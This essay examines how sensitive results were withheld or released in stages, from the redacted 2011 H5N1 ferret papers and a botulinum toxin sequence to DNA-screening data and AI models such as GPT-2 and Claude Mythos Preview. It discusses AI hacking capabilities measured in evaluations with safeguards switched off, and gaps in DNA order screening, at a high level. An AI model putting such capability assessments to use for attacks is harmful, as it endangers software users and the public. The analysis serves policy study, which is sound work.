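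## Biology papers published with details removed or restricted

A security researcher who withholds the details of a flaw can still tell people to install the fix. Biologists rarely have anything similar to offer, and journals have almost never published a dangerous result with details removed. The best-known attempts involved two bird flu papers in 2011, a toxin in 2013 and a test of DNA-screening software in 2025. No known attack has drawn on any of this work, including the parts that were later published in full. The cases can therefore show whether withholding is workable in biology, but they provide little evidence of how much harm it prevents.

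### The advice to redact two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed nearly 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Both teams reported that altered forms of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread that way among mammals.

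The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, what to do with the papers. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On 20 December 2011 the government announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members agreed. The board had no legal power to enforce its advice.

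The board's members called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought the warning alone would provide most of the benefit, since governments could start preparing once they knew such a virus was possible. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board gave this advice mainly because the expected benefits to vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the security risk. The board worried less, at least at first, about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

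The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need should still get the details, as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts, and the government promised to set up secure access. *Science* made its agreement conditional on a written plan for supplying the details to all responsible scientists who asked. The proposal was therefore a form of tiered access that depended on a system that did not yet exist.

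### Nobody to hold the missing pages

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. They included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read both the full and the redacted versions. They then considered who would qualify for the details, who would decide, how to send them safely and whether the details would stay confidential.

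The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, because public health laboratories needed the results soon and nobody could quickly set up a system for restricted access. It preferred full publication after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. It accepted that other papers might need a restricted-access system in future.

Part of the difficulty was legal. A US policy issued that March noted that restricting publication could have consequences under export control law. Export controls generally exempt openly published research, so an American laboratory might have needed a licence to send abroad any details left out of a journal. Classifying the work would have been even less suitable, because the scientists who most needed it were foreign and the United States could not classify Fouchier's research in the Netherlands.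 Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on".

Restricting the papers also raised the question of who had a claim to the results. Both teams had received their virus samples through a WHO network that relies on affected countries to share what they find. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's members had agreed that countries should share viruses and that the recipients should share the benefits. Ten days after the board's advice became public, WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine this agreement. A country that had supplied samples would have had good reason to object if the United States then decided which of that country's scientists could read the findings.

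### How much the redaction would have hidden

The Geneva participants also doubted that redaction would keep the details secret. They observed that the teams had used well-known methods, so knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details fairly easily. Fouchier had described the main result at an influenza conference before the board gave its advice.

This objection is serious if the concern is a state laboratory with its own influenza specialists, but weaker if it is people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could follow a published method but not devise one. Specialists may also overestimate what others can do, as virologists did when they forecast the results of the Active Site trial.

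If the missing details were easy to work out, defenders could work them out too, and publishing them would bring less benefit. But a laboratory that tests dead birds has neither the time nor the facilities to repeat such research, and nobody would want dozens of laboratories to try. Publishing the details would therefore help many defenders who could not work them out themselves, as well as any attackers who could not. The US board emphasised the attackers in December, and the Geneva group emphasised the defenders.

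Nobody tested how much a reader could recover from the redacted versions. For about five months the public had the conclusions without the methods, and no reconstruction is known from that time. But 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had agreed in January to pause this kind of work, so the laboratories best able to fill in the gaps had promised not to try.

### The vote in March 2012

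The board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarification. The two sides disagreed about what Fouchier's paper would let people do:

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon use the paper to cause harm? | Not as it was now written | Yes, it would help immediately and directly |
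| Would it help to monitor the virus in nature? | Yes, and it could inform decisions about vaccines | Perhaps, but not soon, and it could distract from more relevant changes in the virus |
| What would redaction do to international cooperation? | It could damage it | Cooperation mattered, but did not settle the question |

All 18 voters had the full text, a classified briefing and the chance to question the researchers, yet they still disagreed about whether the paper was dangerous. An editor working alone would have had much less information.

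The reversal is weak evidence that the first decision was wrong. Both teams had revised their papers to clarify the results, and the board had new, unpublished information about the virus in nature. Most members now thought the papers less dangerous and more useful than they had in December. They had also learned that restricted access was not an option, which left them closer to a choice between publishing everything and publishing only the conclusions. Even the majority said Fouchier's paper should not include certain further information that could make misuse easier.

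The US health secretary accepted the advice in April, and both papers appeared without redactions. *Nature* published Kawaoka's on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government completed its own review.

The papers have been public for 14 years, and no known attack has used them. This does not show that publication was safe, since perhaps nobody tried. But it does make it hard to credit redaction with preventing an attack in cases where details stayed secret, because no known attack followed full publication either.

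### Deciding before the experiment

The board concluded that the manuscript stage is a bad time to start looking for dangerous research, because by then the work is done, several people have copies, and the researchers expect to publish. The US policy of March 2012 therefore told agencies to look for it among proposals and ongoing projects. If other measures were not enough, agencies could ask researchers to redact a paper, or could classify the work.

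Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, lists seven conditions that a project had to meet under a 2013 framework for funding H5N1 research. One was that researchers expected to share the information widely for the benefit of global health. Under this condition, an experiment whose results would have to stay secret should not get funding. That avoids the problem of restricted access, but it also rules out experiments that might have been worth doing in secret.

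Later US policies kept advance review of projects, though Epstein notes that even the 2024 version covered only government-funded research. The White House issued another policy in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health as saying that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue".

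Reviewing research proposals takes some of the burden off journal editors, who had little preparation for it. Of the 155 life-science journals that replied to a survey described by Holtcamp, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor apparently thought a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Journals will still occasionally have to decide what to print, because reviewing a proposal can't catch a dangerous result that nobody expected.

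### A toxin sequence with a condition for release

In 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because no treatment was known to work against it, and they intended to release the sequence once an effective treatment existed.

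Later tests found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, so the condition was met without a new drug. The sequence became public within about two years of the first report.

This is close to coordinated disclosure in software. It is rare in biology because a later event has to be able to remove the reason for secrecy. The toxin met that requirement unusually well because the danger lay in the apparent lack of a treatment, and a laboratory could test whether one worked. "Once there is a vaccine" would be a much vaguer condition for a virus that might cause a pandemic. A vaccine gives little protection against a pandemic until factories have made enough of it and people in many countries have received it, so the parties could argue for years about whether the condition had been met.

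Stating a condition for release also lets outsiders hold the researchers to it. Without one, someone has to argue for release, and the person who withheld the material can always reply that the danger remains. The H5N1 advice had no such condition, so even if the government had built its access system, the journals would not have known when to print the rest.

Keeping details secret until a treatment works can delay the research needed to find out whether one does. Laboratories without the sequence or a sample could not check whether the toxin was new or untreatable, and it turned out to be more treatable than the first report had suggested. Researchers who withhold details for this reason should therefore say who will test treatments and when, and give those laboratories what they need at the start.

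Earlier, in 2005, the US health department asked *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how vulnerable the milk supply was to the same poison, botulinum toxin. The journal published it anyway, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open research makes people safer. No known attack followed that paper either, so we can't judge from the outcomes which journal made the better choice. The information also differed, since dairies and regulators could act on a warning about the milk supply, whereas few people outside specialist laboratories had any use for the toxin's sequence.

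### Restricted data from a test of DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order often use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. A team from Microsoft and several partner organisations tested how well this software handled proteins designed by AI (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, October 2025).

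AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that a team sent its protein designs to four developers of screening software. The existing versions failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers updated their software, each version missed only a few percent.

The team used another AI tool to predict whether the designs would fold properly, but did not make any of the proteins. Some of the sequences the software missed might have been harmless, so the count does not measure how dangerous the gap was. It does show that the software needed updating, which the developers could do without waiting for laboratory tests.

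The four developers received the designs before the public learned of the result, so they had time to work on a repair first, as developers do with a software flaw. Unlike most people who find software flaws, the team kept its sensitive material restricted after the repair. It published the general finding and overall results in *Science*. The designed sequences are available only to researchers who apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), and the team did not release its own software.

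IBBIS had existed for less than two years when the paper appeared. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* dates its launch to February 2024 and says it maintains a shared, freely available system for screening DNA orders. Microsoft said at the time that the material is divided into tiers by hazard. Applicants say who they are and what they want to do, a committee of experts at IBBIS reviews the request, and those approved sign an agreement on how they will use the data. The arrangement also allows material to be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

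These are answers to most of the questions that the Geneva meeting could not settle in 2012, but the task was much easier. Developers of screening software are few and know one another. The H5N1 details would have had to reach public health laboratories in many countries, some with little reason to trust an American gatekeeper, so a system that works for the developers might fail for those laboratories.

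AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party. IBBIS has no product to protect, which makes it a better judge than Microsoft would be, but one of the paper's lead authors, Tessa Alexanian, worked there. A refused applicant might therefore reasonably want someone else to review the decision.

The numbers of requests, approvals and refusals do not appear to be public. They would be more informative about the system than its written rules are. If nobody applied, the restricted data would be going unused, and if a hundred laboratories had copies, a leak would be much more likely. Decision times matter too, because a developer's software stays outdated while they wait for the data, which could be six months.

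An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought the improvements did not fully solve the problem, and that withholding the software to stop people from developing ways round it further showed how weak this kind of defence is. He is right that screening is unreliable if it depends permanently on keeping its gaps secret. Restricting the data is easier to justify as a temporary measure while suppliers install the updated software and developers work on better versions. It does little to stop people who can repeat the research themselves, because they can learn from the published result that the gap existed.

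NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes using the same approach more widely, with access tiers based on how risky a tool is and checks on who each user is and why they want it.

### Why DNA orders have to be considered together

Once a dangerous sequence has been published, the physical DNA is the main thing left to withhold. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from published genetic data, without a sample of the virus. Journals could no longer withhold a sequence that had been public for two decades, but the companies that sold DNA could still check their customers.

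Screening DNA orders one at a time has the same weakness as reviewing documents one at a time for classification. Each order may be harmless alone, while several together reveal the buyer's aim. In June 2026 an open letter called for US law to require screening and record-keeping. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of companies that make DNA. The letter argues that records are valuable when no single sequence would be worrying on its own, and that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone can trace it.

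In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones from other suppliers. Such a body could detect patterns that no single company could, since each company knows only about its own orders.

Comparing orders has drawbacks, however. A list of what a laboratory buys can reveal its unpublished research, and Epstein and colleagues describe early screening software that ran on the supplier's own computers partly to keep orders confidential. A central record would help investigators, but it would also help anyone who wanted to steal commercial secrets. False alarms are expensive too. As the price of DNA fell in the 2000s, companies found that paying experts to examine doubtful orders used up much of the revenue. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check, but withdrew it within months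 after critics said it would be less effective.

A clearinghouse would be easier to defend if it held only flagged orders and deleted them after a set time. But the purpose of comparing orders is to find patterns among those that nobody flagged, so these limits would also reduce what the comparison could find. As a compromise, suppliers could keep the full records and hand them over only when investigators have a specific reason to ask.

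### Screening rules in late 2026

In the US, nucleic acid synthesis screening was voluntary for most of its history. The government published guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. In April 2024, a framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline.

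NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains which agencies will run the system:

| Who | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Researchers with federal life-science funding | Buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from approved suppliers |
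| Suppliers | Have orders above a minimum length screened, verify customers, report concerns and keep records for at least eight years |
| Providers of screening | Meet federal standards and report flagged orders to the authorities |
| Makers of benchtop DNA machines | Ensure that the machine refuses jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screening |
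| Health and agriculture departments | Keep a public list of approved suppliers |

The biggest change is that NIST will test the screening instead of relying mainly on suppliers' own assurances. The 2025 study showed why testing matters, since the developers learned of the gap in their software only because somebody tested it. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against their whole institution.

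The policy takes effect in stages and will not be fully in force until October 2027. Even then it will cover only buyers with federal money. A private company or an individual can still use a supplier that does no screening. NTI points out that suppliers that screen have had to compete with ones that save money by skipping the checks. Many suppliers will probably screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward, but those with only private customers have little reason to do so.

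This limits what the eight-year records can do. They should help investigators connect purchases from approved suppliers after something has gone wrong. To prevent harm, someone would have to notice the connection while the orders were coming in, and they couldn't check an order against another supplier's records if that supplier kept none.

Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, with binding rules within a year of passage. Unlike the November policy, a law would remain in force under a new president unless Congress repealed it.

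DNA is easy to ship across borders, so national rules also leave gaps. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. Britain was planning tighter controls in August, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026), and *Closing the implementation gap* argues for a common EU system of screening and customer checks. Market pressure could work faster than a treaty, but it has little effect on suppliers that don't sell to the United States.

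## AI models held back or released in stages

An AI company that keeps a model on its own servers can choose who uses the withheld ability, watch how they use it and cut them off. Nobody managed to arrange this kind of control for the bird flu papers. The company can't stop another developer from building a similar model, so restricting access mostly gains time. OpenAI tried restricting access in 2019 with a model that wrote text, and Anthropic tried it in 2026 with a model that could break into computers.

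### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a text in the same style for several paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a paper and the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, but withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November.

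By then outsiders had already copied the full version. On 22 August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size that did about as well on standard tests. They had gathered similar training text and adapted the published code of Grover, the fake-news model. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but they used free credits. A student in Munich, Connor Leahy, had announced his own copy in June and promised to release it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His restraint did not help for long, because Gokaslan and Cohen chose to release theirs.

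Few people therefore had the largest GPT-2 model for about six months, and OpenAI released its own version 75 days after the copy. In November the company reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported that the full model added little to the version released in August. In a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. Outside researchers had trained GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, but this showed only that misuse was possible.

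The lack of reported misuse during GPT-2's staged release is poor evidence that staging worked, because propagandists could already hire cheap human writers and GPT-2 often became incoherent after a page. The delay did give researchers time to study the smaller versions and build detectors, and OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. But detectors protect people only when they are used, and few websites were checking for machine-written text in 2019.

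### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old.

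Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, but it let selected organisations use it through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

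Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* why the company did not simply remove the dangerous part. The model's ability to attack software came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training, and the same improvements made it better at repairing flaws. Data filtering is therefore less promising here than in biology, where a developer can leave out a fairly small body of specialised facts. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but think attackers could gain first if developers release the models carelessly.

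### Proving possession with a hash

By the day of the announcement, makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found. The company couldn't describe the rest without endangering users, and readers had little reason to believe that thousands of undescribed flaws existed. Carlini and colleagues therefore published cryptographic hashes of some of the documents they were withholding.

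A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. One of Anthropic's strings is 56 characters long. The same document always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write another document that produces the same string. When Anthropic publishes its report on a flaw, anyone can run the report through the function and compare the result with the string from April. A match proves that the company had that exact report in April.

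The string looks random and, much like one of Shamir's pieces, reveals nothing about the flaw, but only if nobody can guess the document. Nobody could guess the exact wording of a long technical report, but if Anthropic had hashed a note containing only a file name, an outsider could have hashed every file name in the program until one matched.

A match does not prove that the flaw was serious or that the model found it without help. A company could also publish many hashes and later release only the flattering documents, though readers can count how many hashes remain unmatched. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. But outsiders don't know when Anthropic reported each flaw, so they can't easily tell when a document is overdue. Publishing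 the date of each report beside its hash would fix this and give attackers almost no help.

### From a closed programme to access tiers

In June, Claude Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for the selected organisations, and the public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with dual-use cybersecurity work blocked. The block also stopped security staff from getting help with legitimate work, because people testing their own networks ask for much the same help as people attacking someone else's.

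Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos 5 on 21 August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from people who can instruct the model directly. Someone who receives only a security alert or a suggested fix has much less opportunity to steer it towards harm. Anthropic therefore let its business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 without talking to the model, and began working with security companies to build it into their products. It also announced $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software.

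This arrangement withholds exploit-writing more reliably than it hides flaws. A scan shows where each flaw is, how serious it is and how to fix it, which is at least as informative as the public fixes in Anthropic's patch study. If a customer scans its own private program, that information stays with the customer. But many companies run the same open-source components, so a flaw that one customer learns about may affect thousands of others. For those components, protection depends on checking what customers scan and on how quickly customers report the findings to the maintainers.

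On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single restricted programme with three access tiers for security professionals who pass its checks. Each tier includes the company's most capable models, with fewer requests blocked, and existing Glasswing members moved into one of them. Within six months the company had gone from giving access to about 50 organisations to accepting applications from qualifying security teams.

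By December, the ability that Anthropic had withheld in April was no longer exceptional. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of two OpenAI models by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The simulated network had stronger defences than in AISI's April tests and no deliberately planted way in, and both models broke into it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. As with Fable 5, that depends on how well the safeguards work.

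### Whether public models already had the ability

Withholding Mythos Preview made sense only if people could not get the same help elsewhere. Within days of the announcement, the security company AISLE argued that they largely could. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight models recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

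The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model worked out essentially the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and a third classified the code as safe. The models' rankings also changed completely from one task to the next. Fort concludes that the surrounding system, which directs the search and checks the results, matters more than one exceptional model. He suggests that defenders could do well by running cheap models over everything.

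Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a less encouraging result ten days after Anthropic's announcement. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each of the two flaws and asked them to find the problem, running each model eight times per file. No model gave a complete answer in any of the 80 runs, and in only three did a model name the right function as the main problem and explain part of what was wrong. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, the three leading commercial models recognised the general nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs.

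The two companies were testing different things. Recognising a flaw means identifying what is wrong with a suspicious piece of code. Finding one also means choosing where to look among thousands of functions, nearly all of them sound, without raising too many false alarms. Even a 1% error rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds, as it can with detectors that look for dangerous users.

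AISLE's own follow-up shows how serious this is. After a reader tried the repaired version of the FreeBSD function on one of the models, Fort gave six models the faulty and repaired versions, three times each. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs, but flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. The repaired function closely resembles the faulty one, so the models would presumably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, but a model that flags nearly everything would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. Fort published the follow-up prominently and accepts that small models need a system around them to filter out mistakes.

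The gap between Mythos Preview and public models was widest in a third skill, exploiting flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave known flaws in part of the Firefox browser to Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model. It produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 in a rerun of the experiment. Fort asked small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible plans, some quite different from Mythos Preview's. Nobody tested those plans, and many plausible attacks fail in practice.

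Neither company tested Mythos Preview, so neither could measure how much it added. Semgrep says its whole-file test followed Anthropic's method, but Anthropic's model could run the program, test its guesses and try again, while Semgrep's models apparently only read the code. On the other hand, Semgrep told its models which file contained the flaw, whereas Anthropic spread about a thousand runs over different files in OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. A fair comparison would give the public models the same tools, the same number of attempts and no hint about the file.

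Each company's result also suits its business. AISLE sells a system that uses whichever models work best, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Semgrep found that a language model did better when conventional scanning first picked out suspicious code, and described this as "not unwelcome". Anthropic had a similar interest in its new model looking exceptional.

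The testing in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is more useful because AISI sells none of these products and had access to the model. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

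The withheld model offered more than public models did, but mostly to people who wanted to carry out attacks. A defender who needed a second opinion on a doubtful function could already get one cheaply from a public model. This weakens the argument that the restriction deprived ordinary defenders of much, but it also means the restriction did little to stop capable attackers from finding simpler flaws.

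### How long the lead lasted

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, based on two results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June. AISI found it about as good as closed models from four months earlier on short hacking exercises, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one from nearly seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

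The estimate did not say when an open model would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which AISI counted among the largest jumps it had seen. A month or two of progress at the ordinary rate might not make up for such a jump. Later tests on The Last Ones give a more direct comparison:

| Model | Who could use it | Completed attacks in ten attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organisations | 3 | 22 |
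| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Selected organisations | 6 | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, June | Anyone, open-weight | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3, July | Anyone, with open weights planned for later that month | 1 | 17 |
| Best US models in the July comparison | Closed | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the May result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack once. This was only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 was much less consistent, and it was weak at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best models succeeded on an average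 of 20.

By then, four publicly released closed models could also carry out the attack, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The agencies tested the US models with safeguards off, so an ordinary user might not have got the same help. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closest to ending Anthropic's lead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security companies tested the model, before releasing them. Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview at building complete exploits without human help, and cite CAISI's 17 September finding that it was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. By that comparison, Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a little over five months.

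Other measurements put GLM-5.3 somewhat lower. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If he counts from GLM-5.3's launch in August, those models date from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 complicated attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model. These tests differ from the one AISI used in April, so GLM-5.3 may match Mythos Preview at writing exploits but be worse at sustaining a long attack.

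Price affects who can use such a model once it is available. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can close some of the gap with a better model by distillation, which means training its own model on the better model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of this in early 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models.

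The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's hacking results support the accusation. One possible reason is that a model trained on another's public answers would pick up general skill but little of what the other model refuses to provide. That could explain why Kimi K3 failed to complete any exploits, but so could less computing power or a decision to spend training time on other things. The test scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

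If distillation did play a part, withholding Mythos Preview probably lengthened the lead. Only about 50 organisations can use it, so a rival can collect fewer answers from it than from a public model, which anyone with an account can question. Blocking hacking requests on the public version would help less, because permitted answers can also pass on some of the ability, as they did in the experiments described earlier. Wider access through security products means more customers to monitor, but customers who see only a list of flaws get less to train on than those who can read the model's full answers.

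### What the delay bought

The clearest result of Project Glasswing is the number of flaws it found in critical software, which Fasano and colleagues put at more than 10,000. The model's reports seem to have been fairly reliable, at least early on. Carlini and colleagues report that contractors reviewed 198 of them by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. People were already the bottleneck in April, when Anthropic was paying contractors to check reports before sending them so that volunteer maintainers wouldn't be swamped. Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April, the maker released a fix exactly 90 days later, and owners then repaired half of the remaining systems every 87 days, the median Moody's found for flaws under attack. Only about 44% of systems would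 have been repaired by 17 September. The share would have been far higher for a browser that updates itself. If the partners found a flaw in August, hardly any of the head start would have been left for fixing it.

A count of flaws fixed by the day GLM-5.3's weights came out would therefore be much more informative than the figure of 10,000. A count of how many of those flaws GLM-5.3 can find would be better still. Fixing the ones it can find may have prevented attacks in autumn 2026, but fixing the flaws early did little that year if an open model would have missed most of them for another year. Anthropic could run that test, since it has the list of flaws and anyone can download the model.

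Misuse is harder to assess. Anthropic's August account of the programme mentions no misuse by participants, but they were vetted organisations with a strong interest in keeping their access. The period after GLM-5.3 became available is more informative. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revisits his earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He had pointed out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, there was little public evidence of much change.

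A wave of disclosures of critical flaws followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" understates a costly period of repair. He now gives more credit to people who predicted instability but not disaster. He also points out that anyone using Epoch AI's Firefox attack would still have had to lure victims to a particular web page.

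The quiet September and the busy October don't show what an April release would have done. By September the Glasswing partners had been finding flaws for five months, so a calm month would be expected whether the head start had worked or the danger had been exaggerated. A wave of disclosures may mean that defenders are using the new tools. Even a rise in attacks would be hard to attribute to GLM-5.3, because Google's count of exploited flaws was already rising before the model came out.

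Anthropic's decision compares well with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in one respect. A software maker with early access to Anthropic's model could repair its own product, while OpenAI's delay gave most people nothing in particular to do. The benefit of such a delay depends more on how many repairs can be made during it than on its length, and the $4 million for open-source groups was small compared with the work that thousands of new flaws would create. The $35 million in August addressed this, but it arrived just as Z.ai was about to release its model.

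### Defenders outside the programme

Restricting the model also had drawbacks. The first partners were mostly large technology companies that already employed many security specialists. Their work protected everyone who uses their products, but it did little for a hospital's own software or a small company's badly configured network, because the partners were not examining those. Such organisations had to wait for the August products or make do with public models, even though AISI had warned in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

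Fort worries that talk of a uniquely powerful secret model could discourage organisations from adopting tools they can already get, and leave one company in control of an important defence. His concern has some merit, though his company sells an alternative to that model. Lambert thinks open models provide some balance. Defenders can adapt them and run them privately on confidential code, and no company can withdraw them. However, attackers get the same freedom. A hospital without staff to install fixes also won't gain much from another program that finds flaws.

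Anthropic's choice of who got the head start also raises a question of fairness, since some of the partners compete with companies that were left out. Anthropic also planned to charge participants for use beyond the free credits. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such work, which would resemble the arrangement for the restricted biology data.

The public had to judge the model largely from Anthropic's description. AISI's tests reduced this problem within weeks, but they measured attacks on simulated networks, and most outside researchers could not check the claims about the model's ability to find flaws. AISLE and Semgrep argued about what the model had added without being able to use it. Anthropic could have let more researchers test the model without wider risk by having a few independent teams run it on old flaws that had already been fixed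 and publish its scores beside those of public models.

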